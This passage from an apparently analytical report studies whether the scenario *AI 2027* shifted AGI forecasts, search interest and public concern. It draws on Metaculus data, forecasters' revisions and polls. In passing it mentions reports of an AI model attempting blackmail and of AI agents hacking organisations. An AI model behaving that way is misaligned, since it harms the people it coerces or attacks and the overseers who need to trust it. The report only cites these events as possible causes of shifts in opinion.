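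The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Title searches were close to zero until April 2025 and then jumped, so the estimate would depend heavily on a few weeks. If anything else made people think about superintelligence in those weeks, its effect would be attributed to the scenario unless G captured it. For example, the release of o3 on 16 April would raise general interest in AI, but it might raise interest in superintelligence by more than usual. Later bursts of title searches, such as one following the YouTube video, would help because each would coincide with different news. If issue searches rose every time, a coincidence would be less likely.

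Reverse causation would remain a problem. Someone frightened by a news story may look up AI risk, come across the scenario in the results and then search for it by name. The interest in AI risk came first, but both searches fall in the same week in weekly data, so the model would attribute the interest to the scenario. Restricting the data to searches from Washington would not isolate policy attention, because no one can separate a committee aide's searches from a student's. Google Trends figures for individual cities are also noisier and contain more zeros than those for larger areas.

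### Comparison terms and a test for lasting effects

A better design compares issue searches with other terms that would react differently to a scenario.

| Comparison term | What it would suggest if it rose as much as "AI takeover" |
|---|---|
| "Pizza" | Google changed how it collects or processes the data |
| "ChatGPT" | Interest in AI rose across the board |
| "Deepfake" | People became more worried about AI, but not specifically about losing control of it |

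If searches for "AI takeover" rise and searches for comparison terms such as "deepfake" don't, the scenario becomes a more plausible cause, as does any other news about AI escaping control. But a frightening scenario might make people worry about every kind of AI harm and search more for "deepfake" too, in which case the comparison would understate the scenario's effect.

The test should also look past the first two weeks, since a brief burst of curiosity is hardly a shift in attention. A researcher could fix two periods in advance, say the 12 weeks before publication and a period starting four weeks after it. In a hypothetical example, average searches for "AI takeover" rise from 20 in the first period to 30 in the second, an increase of 50%, while the comparison terms rise from 40 to 48 on the same scale, an increase of 20%. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so searches for "AI takeover"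 are 25% higher than if they had grown at the same rate as the comparison terms.

For *AI 2027*, the later period would have to run from 1 May to 4 June 2025, because the unexplained jump in searches came on 5 June. A second check could start in August, after the drop. Waiting longer gives better evidence that a persistent rise is a lasting shift, but it also allows more time for other events to have caused the rise. Running the same test, with the same terms and periods, on *Situational Awareness* and on Yudkowsky and Soares's book would show whether issue searches regularly stay higher after a prominent text comes out or did so only in the spring of 2025.

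## Movements in published AGI forecasts

Published forecasts state when people expect AGI, whereas search data can show only that people looked it up. Some forecasters have revised their dates in public for years. If *AI 2027* made these forecasters expect AGI sooner, their dates should have moved earlier after April 2025, or at least moved later by less than they otherwise would have.

### How Metaculus arrives at a date

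Journalists and researchers often quote the AGI date on Metaculus, a website where anyone can sign up and forecast. On a question about a date, each forecaster enters a probability distribution. Metaculus combines these into a "community prediction", giving recent forecasts more weight, and reports the median. Forecasters can revise or withdraw their forecast at any time, or "reaffirm" it by entering it again.

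The platform has given newer forecasts much more weight than older ones. It has numbered forecasts from the oldest (1) to the newest and given the nth forecast a weight proportional to e^√n. With 360 forecasters, a forecast followed by 100 others counts for about 6% as much as the latest one. This lets the community prediction respond quickly to news, but it also gives a lot of influence to the people who happened to forecast most recently.

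In *Analysing individual contributions to the Metaculus*, a Metaculus employee recalculated the community prediction on past questions, leaving out one user at a time. Most users made little difference, but even on questions with more than 100 forecasters, one person could improve or worsen the accuracy score by 5–10%. The employee described the recency-weighted median as "a bit jumpy".

### What the AGI question measures

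The main AGI question opened in August 2020. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which stores a copy of the page, the question requires a single AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to unmask it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, and do well on a programming test. Anthony (2020) had already posed an easier version, often called "weak AGI", in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*.

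80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the main definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the model car test could delay the date until long after AI can do most office work. A system could also pass all four tests without being able to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea. This is a problem for anyone using the question to test the influence of *AI 2027*, because the scenario's plot depends on AI automating AI research. A forecaster could come to expect automated research in 2027 but hardly change their Metaculus date because they doubt that anyone will get round to the model car test. News of progress in robotics could also move the date, even if the scenario had no influence.

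The platform's administrators decide when the conditions are met. They can resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts are unclear, or annul it if the wording is flawed, and in either case nobody gets a score. Some forecasters may therefore be predicting how the administrators will read the rules as well as what AI will do.

Metaculus has a good record overall. Its *Less Noise, More Truth* reports that events the site rates 70% likely happen roughly 70% of the time. But that record covers only resolved questions, and forecasters get no score on the AGI question until it resolves. Someone whose median is 2045 may wait two decades to learn whether they were wrong. Forecasters also have no money at stake, so nobody profits from spotting a mistake.

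The lack of feedback may help explain some odd combinations of forecasts. In late October 2025, the median date was October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for the main AGI question, a gap of 68 months. Yet forecasters on a related question expected superintelligence, which should easily pass the AGI tests, only 33 months after weak AGI. These forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because the median gap between two events need not equal the gap between their medians, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for AGI. Still, readers would get a very different impression of Metaculus forecasts depending on which figure they saw quoted.

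Forecasters can correct their errors faster on short-range questions than on the question of when AGI will arrive, which provides no early misses to learn from. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 94% by September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters had also underestimated progress, and that his own forecasts improved once he had seen the early misses.

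### The jump of April 2022

In April 2022, the AGI date on Metaculus moved six years earlier, to 2036. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) called this a massive update and credited recent AI papers. A commenter noticed that 60 forecasters had joined in the previous few days, an increase of about 20%. The papers had set off some alarmed posts on LessWrong, a forum popular with people worried about AI, so the new forecasters may have been unusually worried themselves. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their dates or people with earlier dates had joined.

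A composition effect is a change in a group's average caused by a change in who takes part, without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus gives an example in its instructions. Alex puts an event at 80% and Bailey puts it at 60%. When Cedar joins on the second day with a forecast of 20%, the community prediction falls from 70% to 60%. It falls to 50% when Bailey withdraws after the third day, although none of the three has revised a forecast.

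For a group of forecasters that nobody leaves,

change in the mean date = s × r + (1 − s) × g,

where s is the share of the enlarged group who were there before, r is the average change in their dates, and g is the gap between the newcomers' average and the old average. Suppose 60 people join 300, and the newcomers' dates are on average 12 years earlier. If none of the original 300 revises (r = 0), the mean still falls by a sixth of 12 years, which is two years.

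A median behaves differently because it depends on how many forecasts fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are. In the invented group below, 100 of the original forecasters say 2032, 100 say 2040 and 100 say 2054, while the 60 newcomers all say 2030.

| Summary of the group's dates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2042 | 2040 |
| Plain median | 2040 | 2040 |
| Median with Metaculus weights | 2040 | 2030 |

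When the forecasters are ordered by date, adding the newcomers moves the midpoint from the 150th of the original forecasters to the 120th. Both said 2040, so the plain median does not change, and it would not have changed even if every newcomer had said 2024. It would have fallen somewhat if the original dates had been more spread out around the middle.

The last row assumes that early and late dates were evenly mixed among the older forecasts. The newest 60 of 360 forecasts then get about 83% of the total weight, so they alone set the median. People often recommend a median because a few extreme answers can't move it much, but recency weighting removes most of that protection when many new forecasts arrive at once.

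Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, so newcomers who expected AGI in the mid-2030s could have produced the six-year drop of April 2022 on their own. Existing forecasters who revised that week could also have done so, because a revision counts as a recent forecast. With a plain mean, newcomers alone could not have caused the drop, because they would have needed dates 36 years earlier than everyone else's, or about 2006 in a group expecting AGI around 2042.

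Individual forecast histories would settle the matter. A researcher with access to them could compare each forecast standing on 1 April 2022 with the same person's forecast a month later. Forecasters who did nothing are hard to interpret because they may have changed their minds without returning to the site. Those who reaffirmed are more useful because they chose to enter the same date again. But reaffirming makes an old forecast count as new, so it can move the community prediction even though the person's view is unchanged.

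### The date from 2021 to 2026

Forecasts recorded at different times give a rough history of the main question. The earlier ones come from Leong's (2023) post *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, the comments on it, and 80,000 Hours. The later ones come from stored copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), including two in the Longterm Wiki.

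| Reading | Median date for AGI | Events around then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | New papers on language models |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2033 | ChatGPT, then GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 2031 | OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 | |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | *AI 2027* in April; GPT-5 in August |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | |
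| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | Rapid progress in coding agents |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | |

Each stored copy is dated by when someone saved it, so the forecast may be slightly older. Other accounts disagree about the early years. For 2020, 80,000 Hours gives a forecast of AGI in 50 years, while two commenters on Leong's 2022 post remembered a date of 2032. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, written in 2023, gives the previous year's date as mid-2057, two decades later than the date Leong recorded in April 2022. Only a full download from the platform could show which account is right.

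On these readings, the biggest move came before ChatGPT. The forecast date moved 11 years earlier between October 2021 and April 2022, then only about three years earlier over the next eleven months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. New Savanna's blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) reported a date of October 2027 nine days after ChatGPT came out, for what was apparently the weak AGI question, which the blog had been following. The blogger thought the release had moved the date "not by much", if at all. The date had been March 2029 in early July, but there was no reading in between, so the change could have come at any time that autumn.

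A trend line through such data can mislead. In the comments on Leong's 2023 post, one reader fitted a straight line to the whole series, found that the forecast date was getting 5.5 years closer every year, and extrapolated to AGI in October 2025. Using only data from 2022 onwards, the same reader got 31 October 2023. Another reader pointed out that the data could equally show one steep drop in early 2022 and little movement afterwards. In that case, an analyst relying on the straight line would attribute to ChatGPT a change that had mostly happened before its release, and could make the same mistake with *AI 2027*.

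In 2025, the forecasts moved later instead. Between the February and August copies, the median date for AGI went from April 2030 to July 2032. The date by which forecasters saw a 25% chance of AGI went from October 2026 to November 2027, and the date for a 75% chance went from April 2038 to December 2041. Over the whole year, the median moved from July 2031 to November 2033.

Part of this shift comes from the passage of time. When AGI fails to arrive, a consistent forecaster moves the probability from past dates to the remaining ones, which makes the median later. If p is the probability that AGI would have arrived by now, the new median is the date at which the old distribution reached (1 + p)/2. Suppose forecasters in February 2025 gave AGI a 5% chance of arriving by August. Their new median would be the old 52.5% point, which was less than a year after the old median in the February figures.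 The actual shift was 27 months, so most of it needs another explanation.

Between late October 2025 and March 2026, the forecast date for weak AGI moved from October 2027 to April 2028, according to a copy in the Longterm Wiki, while the date for the harder question became about nine months earlier. Someone who looked at only one question could conclude that timelines had lengthened or shortened that winter, depending on which one they chose.

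New forecasters may also have affected the 2025 figures. The total number of forecasters grew from 1,499 to 1,741 between the February and August copies. For these 242 people to account for the whole shift in a plain mean, their dates would need to be about 16 years later on average than everyone else's. That isn't impossible, but people who joined because they had read *AI 2027* would more likely have had early dates. The new forecasts could therefore have hidden some of the shift toward later dates among existing forecasters.

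### Forecasters who published more than one date

Comparing the same people over time avoids the composition effect. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* collected dates from 13 named forecasters, FutureSearch itself and Metaculus. Each had given at least two forecasts between 2023 and April 2026, with some indication of uncertainty. The list includes Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

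Most forecasters in the comparison moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with a few exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to earlier dates, including the person who compiled the comparison.

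The milestone was the point at which AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. FutureSearch admitted that fitting some forecasters to this definition was a stretch. The comparison also rounds the forecasts to four points in time, so a change made in January 2026 can appear as one from late 2025. It leaves out anyone who never published a second date, including most famous people in AI. People who publicly change their forecasts may be more responsive to news than those who don't.

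The 13 are also not independent. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote *AI 2027*, so their forecasts aren't evidence of how it affected its readers. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, also on the list, had been developing. When he gave a later date that August, he credited a conversation with Greenblatt, another forecaster on the list. If six forecasters were each equally likely to move earlier or later, five or more would move later about 11% of the time. Because these forecasters discuss timelines with each other, five moves in the same direction are weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

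Their reasons for moving later were mostly about AI progress. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that he now thought AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. He had thought that AI might be able to do eight-hour programming tasks half the time by then if companies' greatly expanded training had paid off quickly, but progress had been only somewhat faster than its historical rate. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes a wider swing. He said short timelines "swept the AI world" after OpenAI's first reasoning models, but in the second half of the year forecasts became longer than they had been before those models.

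That episode of Wiblin's podcast came out in February 2026, just as opinion was turning again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) called it possibly "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

### The *AI 2027* writers' revisions

Kokotajlo and Lifland have published more of their forecasting history than almost anyone. The AI Futures Project has compiled their median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, using its strict definition of the term. The April 2026 figures are approximate because the group reported only that its medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half.

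| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 (early for Kokotajlo, July for Lifland) | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* published | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

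Lifland's forecast date for AGI moved 29 years closer before *AI 2027* was published. In 2022, he was surprised by how quickly AI improved on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge. By early 2024, he had moved his date to 2038. He attributes that change to faster progress than he had expected, probably including GPT-4, though he isn't sure. He thinks his next move, to 2035, was at least partly due to spending time around people with shorter timelines. Early versions of the scenario's forecasting model then gave earlier dates than he expected, and he moved to 2032. Working on the scenario therefore seems to have changed the timeline of at least one of its writers before publication.

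After publication, he moved his forecast to 2033 because of corrections to that model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. He later moved it to 2035 because of a new model. Kokotajlo's explanation in November 2025 was that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

Press reports correctly said that the writers expected AGI later than before, but they confused the mode with the median and so exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's new AGI median of December 2030 is about three and a half years after mid-2027, but his median had moved by only about two and a half years. Several newspapers also took the date on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view, although by default the site used settings from Lifland, who expected AGI later.

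By April 2026, the direction had reversed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of programming tasks AI could do was doubling every four months, down from his earlier estimate of 5.5. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered his estimate of how long a task AI would need to handle before it could replace a company's programmers, from three years of human work to one.

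In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly closer again and redefined them to assume that AI would advance as fast as technically possible. The group had not previously made clear whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI progress. A forecaster who stopped allowing for such a slowdown would publish an earlier date without any new view about the technology.

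The latest revision was the most abrupt. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months before, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's forecast. Lifland and colleagues all now expected that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers during 2027, and their probabilities of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the revision.

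### Did the scenario bring dates forward?

The timing counts against *AI 2027* having had a large and lasting effect on these forecasters. They were among the people most likely to read it, and most of those who changed their dates that year moved them later. It is also doubtful that the scenario influenced Todd, the only named forecaster who moved earlier. In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out, Todd had already published an article arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

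Dates might have moved even later without the scenario, since disappointing news could have outweighed a real effect. But this explanation becomes less plausible as the claimed effect grows. If the scenario made the Metaculus date at the end of 2025 two years earlier than it would otherwise have been, the date without it would have been November 2035, more than four years later than at the start of the year. The reasons forecasters gave for moving later don't suggest a shift that large. An effect of a few months could easily be hidden in the data.

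A short-lived effect could also go unseen. With one reading in February and the next in August, the date might have dropped in April and recovered by June. Drafts and the tabletop exercise may also have had some effect before publication. The low reading of April 2030 in the February copy could partly reflect their influence, though the new reasoning models are a more obvious explanation.

Forecasters who moved to earlier dates in 2026 cited coding agents and METR's measurements, which would have been news with or without *AI 2027*, so timing alone is not a reason to credit the scenario. In one small exception, Kokotajlo measured progress against the scenario in August 2026 and judged that it was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace. He moved his date for AI that could replace a company's programmers one month earlier to account for this. Other forecasters may have used the scenario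 in the same way, in which case it could keep affecting timelines by changing how people turn news into dates.

These forecasts all come from people who had been forecasting AGI for years and already knew most of the scenario's arguments. Kokotajlo's median, for example, had been 2030 or earlier since November 2020. Readers who had never thought about when AGI might arrive could have changed their views much more, but they probably never entered a date on Metaculus.

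## Opinion surveys taken before and after publication

Pollsters can survey people who don't make forecasts on Metaculus, but to test a scenario's influence, they must have asked the same question before it was published. The main national polls that allow this comparison measure worry about AI, not when people expect it to arrive.

### Fresh samples and panels

In most tracking polls, the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. Two such polls show whether the average answer changed, but not who changed their mind. If the share of people worried about AI goes from 40% to 43%, 3% of people may have become worried, or 20% may have become worried while 17% stopped worrying. A scenario that frightened some readers and reassured as many others would not change the average.

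In a panel survey, researchers question the same people before and after publication. They can then see opinions shift in both directions, and can compare how each person's answers changed among a scenario's readers and non-readers. Counting only people who answered both times also removes composition effects, which are changes in the results caused by differences in who responded.

Panels also measure change more precisely. Suppose 1,000 people answer twice, and 5% become worried while 3% stop. The net rise is two points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. With two fresh samples of 1,000, the margin on the change would be about 4.4 points, too wide to distinguish the rise from chance. But people drop out of panels, and those who stay may care more about AI than those who leave. Answering questions about AGI every month could also prompt some of them to read about it.

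### A million readers in a national poll

*AI 2027* had about a million visitors in its first weeks. Suppose, generously, that they were all American adults and all read the text. There are about 270 million American adults, so the readers would be about 0.4% of them. Suppose also that the scenario made each reader ten percentage points more likely to tell a pollster that they worry about AI, which would be a large effect for one text. The national figure would then rise by

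0.004 × 10 = 0.04 points.

A poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of about three percentage points, which is about 75 times as large as a change of 0.04 points. The two polls would each need about 12 million respondents for a change that small to stand out from chance.

The next calculation includes people reached through video and press coverage. Its assumptions are that every view of the 80,000 Hours video came from a different American adult, that another 50 million people heard a summary in the news, and that people with less contact changed their opinions less.

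| Contact with the scenario | People | Share of US adults | Effect on each | Effect on the national figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the text | 1 million | 0.4% | 10 points | 0.04 points |
| Watched the video | 9 million | 3.3% | 5 points | 0.17 points |
| Heard a summary | 50 million | 18.5% | 1 point | 0.19 points |
| Total | 60 million | 22% | | 0.4 points |

Detecting a 0.4-point change would still take about 120,000 people in each poll. Even if all 60 million people moved by the full ten points, the national figure would rise by only 2.2 points, which is half the margin of error for a change between two ordinary polls.

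A flat national poll is little evidence that a scenario failed to change its readers' views, because those readers may be a small share of the public. This is also a reason to doubt that a scenario caused a large rise in national concern. If it raised concern by ten points among the people it reached, it would have to reach 60% of the country to raise the national figure by six points.

An effect would be easier to detect in small elite groups. Suppose 300 congressional aides handle technology policy and 90 of them read the scenario. The same ten-point effect on each reader would move the group by three points, about 80 times as much as in the national poll. A researcher could also try to question all 300 twice, which would remove sampling error if everyone answered. These are also the people the claim about politicians concerns.

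Aides choose what they read, so their answers from before publication matter. Self-selection can be extreme. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), before a Harvard event on AI and extinction began, the median audience member already put the risk at 40–60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers. The questions were worded slightly differently, but the difference is hardly enough to explain such a gap.

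### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two very similar surveys of AI researchers who had recently published at leading venues. The first had 738 respondents in the summer of 2022, and the second had 2,778 in October 2023. Respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047 between the two surveys. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

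This 13-year shift happened before any of the five main scenarios was published. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out between the two surveys, and the surveys can't show how much each contributed. If the same shift had happened between surveys in 2024 and 2025, many people would surely have credited *AI 2027* with it.

As the researchers' timelines shortened, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. Using worry as a proxy for timelines would therefore have wrongly suggested that timelines had lengthened.

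The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues, up from two in 2022. The wider pool doesn't seem to explain the shift, because in 2023 researchers from the original two venues gave answers much like everyone else's. Only 17% of those contacted took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023, but Grace and colleagues looked for signs that participants differed from those who declined and found none large enough to matter much.

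Changing the wording of a survey question can move the forecast date more than a year of news did. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being feasible, and their answers put the 50% date 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible by fixed years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. A separate question about when machines could do every occupation produced a date of 2116. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the published dates also depend on judgment calls about how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same question and the same calculation both times.

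Many respondents may have been making up their answers on the spot. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, written before he worked on *AI 2027*, Alexander points out that the 2022 group expected AI to need until 2027 to play poker as well as a World Series winner, which an AI had already done in 2019. A vivid story might easily sway people without a settled view, but they might also give a different answer again a month later.

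Alexander notes that only 45 of the roughly 740 people in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016, so it was essentially a fresh sample. A 2019 survey did return to some of the 2016 respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that their combined date for a 50% chance moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. That shift was slightly larger than the famous one of 2022–23, but it was not statistically significant, probably because too few people answered both surveys.

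A later wave of the survey could measure opinion shortly before *AI 2027* was published. In July 2025, Katja Grace, who leads these surveys, wrote that the 2024 results "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). But as of January 2026, the blog of her research group, AI Impacts, listed no results from any wave after 2023. Even with the 2024 results, someone would need to repeat the survey after the scenario's publication in April 2025, and many other things could change opinion in the year between waves.

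### An expert panel that started two months late

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to what is needed. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up to question AI experts, "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and members of the public every month for three years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that following the same people may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

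In its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel answered a question from its first wave for the second time. It asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, while level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of those who completed both waves:

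| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters across the two surveys. Of these, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% went up by more than one level, and 11% went down by more than one. Surveying different people each time would have shown only the small net rise, not that about a quarter of participants had changed their answers substantially, in both directions. The percentages correspond to about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If each large change were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur more than a fifth of the time.

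The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, which makes the shift in the same answers look larger. A small change in probabilities can change which outcome an expert considers most likely, just as it can move a forecaster's modal year for AGI.

The LEAP results cannot show whether *AI 2027* changed people's views. The first wave began in June 2025, two months after the scenario came out, so anyone it had persuaded would already have given a changed answer. The repeated question is also about AI's impact by 2040, not when AGI will arrive. LEAP does show that the answers of most informed people changed very little during nine months of heavy AI news, so a claim that reading one document changed such people's views a lot would need strong evidence.

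LEAP is better placed to measure the effect of *AI 2040*, which came out on 9 July 2026, because its spring wave included an AGI question two months before publication. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected that agreement in 2050. This implies roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050 (80% times 50%), so the unconditional median would fall some years later. Asking what other panelists will agree on can also cause confusion, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its introduction to the panel after an error involving this kind of framing. A follow-up would also have to separate the scenario's effect from that of the Hugging Face attack.

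### Tracking polls on the end of the human race

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans since 2023 how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Its readings happen to fall on both sides of *AI 2027*:

| When | Very or somewhat concerned | Published since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% | |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | *Situational Awareness* |
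| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* |

The 2023 figure comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults, and the late 2024 one from a report by MarketingProfs, a marketing website. YouGov published the comparison between March and June 2025.

That six-point rise is weak evidence that the scenario changed public opinion. YouGov (2025) gives the March poll a margin of error of four points. If June's was the same, the margin on the change is about 5.7 points, so the rise only just exceeds it. By the earlier arithmetic, *AI 2027* would have needed to reach well over half of American adults to produce the rise directly, and the 80,000 Hours video did not come out until July. The release of o3, reports of a model attempting blackmail and Amodei's warning about jobs all fell within the same three months and could also have contributed.

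The rise is less striking in the longer series. Concern was lower in June 2025 than in 2023, and it had fallen by ten points over a period that included the publication of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, though this timing doesn't show that the essay reduced concern. The 2023 question also came last in a three-question poll, so the earlier questions may have affected the answers.

Another YouGov question shows no shift in caution or concern about AI. In March 2025, 54% of Americans described themselves as cautious about advances in AI and 47% as concerned. YouGov (2026) asked again in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026, a day short of a year after *AI 2027* came out, and found the same figures. The share who were skeptical fell from 44% to 38%. The extinction question and this one may measure different feelings, but an analyst who chose between them after seeing the results could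 argue either that opinion had shifted or that it hadn't.

Concern has since risen mainly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A scenario could produce this pattern only if its audience was mostly liberal or if liberals found it far more convincing. The first seems doubtful for *AI 2027*, since Kokotajlo discussed it with the conservative host Glenn Beck as well as on a *New York Times* podcast, according to the AI Futures Project. Attitudes to a Republican president who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible are a simpler explanation. A poll later that month similarly found that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect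 big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)).

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The 30-point difference from YouGov's 43% in June 2025 may not reflect a rise in concern, because the surveys asked different questions. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, and it is easier to worry about a "potential threat".

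Quinnipiac's own repeated questions are safer to compare. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in a poll released on 16 April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). That is more than twice the rise in YouGov's extinction question the previous spring, although job losses are not central to the plot of *AI 2027*. The earlier Quinnipiac poll came out 13 days after the scenario, so it is not a clean pre-publication baseline.

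### Gallup's "most important problem"

People who worry about AI do not always treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Since 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI, only about 2% did both, so most of those who named AI did not think it was likely to cause extinction.

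Gallup sets an even harder test by regularly asking Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" without offering a list of answers. *AI 2027* forecasts that only 4% will name AI in 2027, even after AI has become extremely capable at hacking. Soon after publication, the AI Futures Project defended this figure by arguing that the most frightening abilities would stay secret and that the poll barely moves even for problems that worry many people. Climate change had scored 1% the month before.

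So far, the writers' caution looks justified. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate row for AI, only one for the advancement of computers and technology. That row was below 0.5% from May to July 2026 and 1% in August and September. The share would have to quadruple to reach the scenario's figure, and some respondents in that 1% may have meant phones or social media.

Epoch AI, a research group, analysed predictions from 421 people who follow AI closely, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name technology by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 0.625%, up from about 0.45% for most of 2024. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the project's staff did better than most on this question.

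The rise from 0.45% to 0.625% is about 470,000 adults. For *AI 2027* to have caused all of it through its website, nearly half of its first million visitors would have had to be Americans who came to see technology as the country's biggest problem. This is very unlikely, but the lack of a larger rise is also little evidence against the scenario's influence. Gallup's figure was only 1% in September 2026, even after AI agents had hacked other organisations that summer, so the survey could easily have missed a change in policy attention in 2025.

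### What a survey should ask

A survey designed to test a scenario's influence would suit congressional aides better than the general public. It could put these questions to the same aides every few months, in this order:

1. By what year is there a 50% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks?
2. How many hours did you spend on AI policy last week?
3. If your answers have changed since last time, what changed them?
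4. Which of these texts have you read, watched a video about or heard someone describe?
5. When did you first come across each one?

The list of texts comes late in the questionnaire because naming *AI 2027* at the start would remind people of it and could affect the dates they give. The list should include an invented title, since some people say they have read things they haven't. In a national sample of 1,000, about four people would have read the scenario under the generous assumptions above. If another 2% wrongly said they had, 20 of the 24 apparent readers would not have read it, and comparing "readers" with everyone else would be almost meaningless. A sample of aides would contain far more real readers, so the same rate of false claims would distort the comparison much less.

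Researchers should take a person's earlier view from the answer they recorded at the time. Someone who now expects AGI in 2029 may sincerely but wrongly remember having always thought so, or may exaggerate how far a favourite text moved them. The survey therefore has to start before the scenario comes out, so running it continuously makes more sense than starting once a text is already famous.

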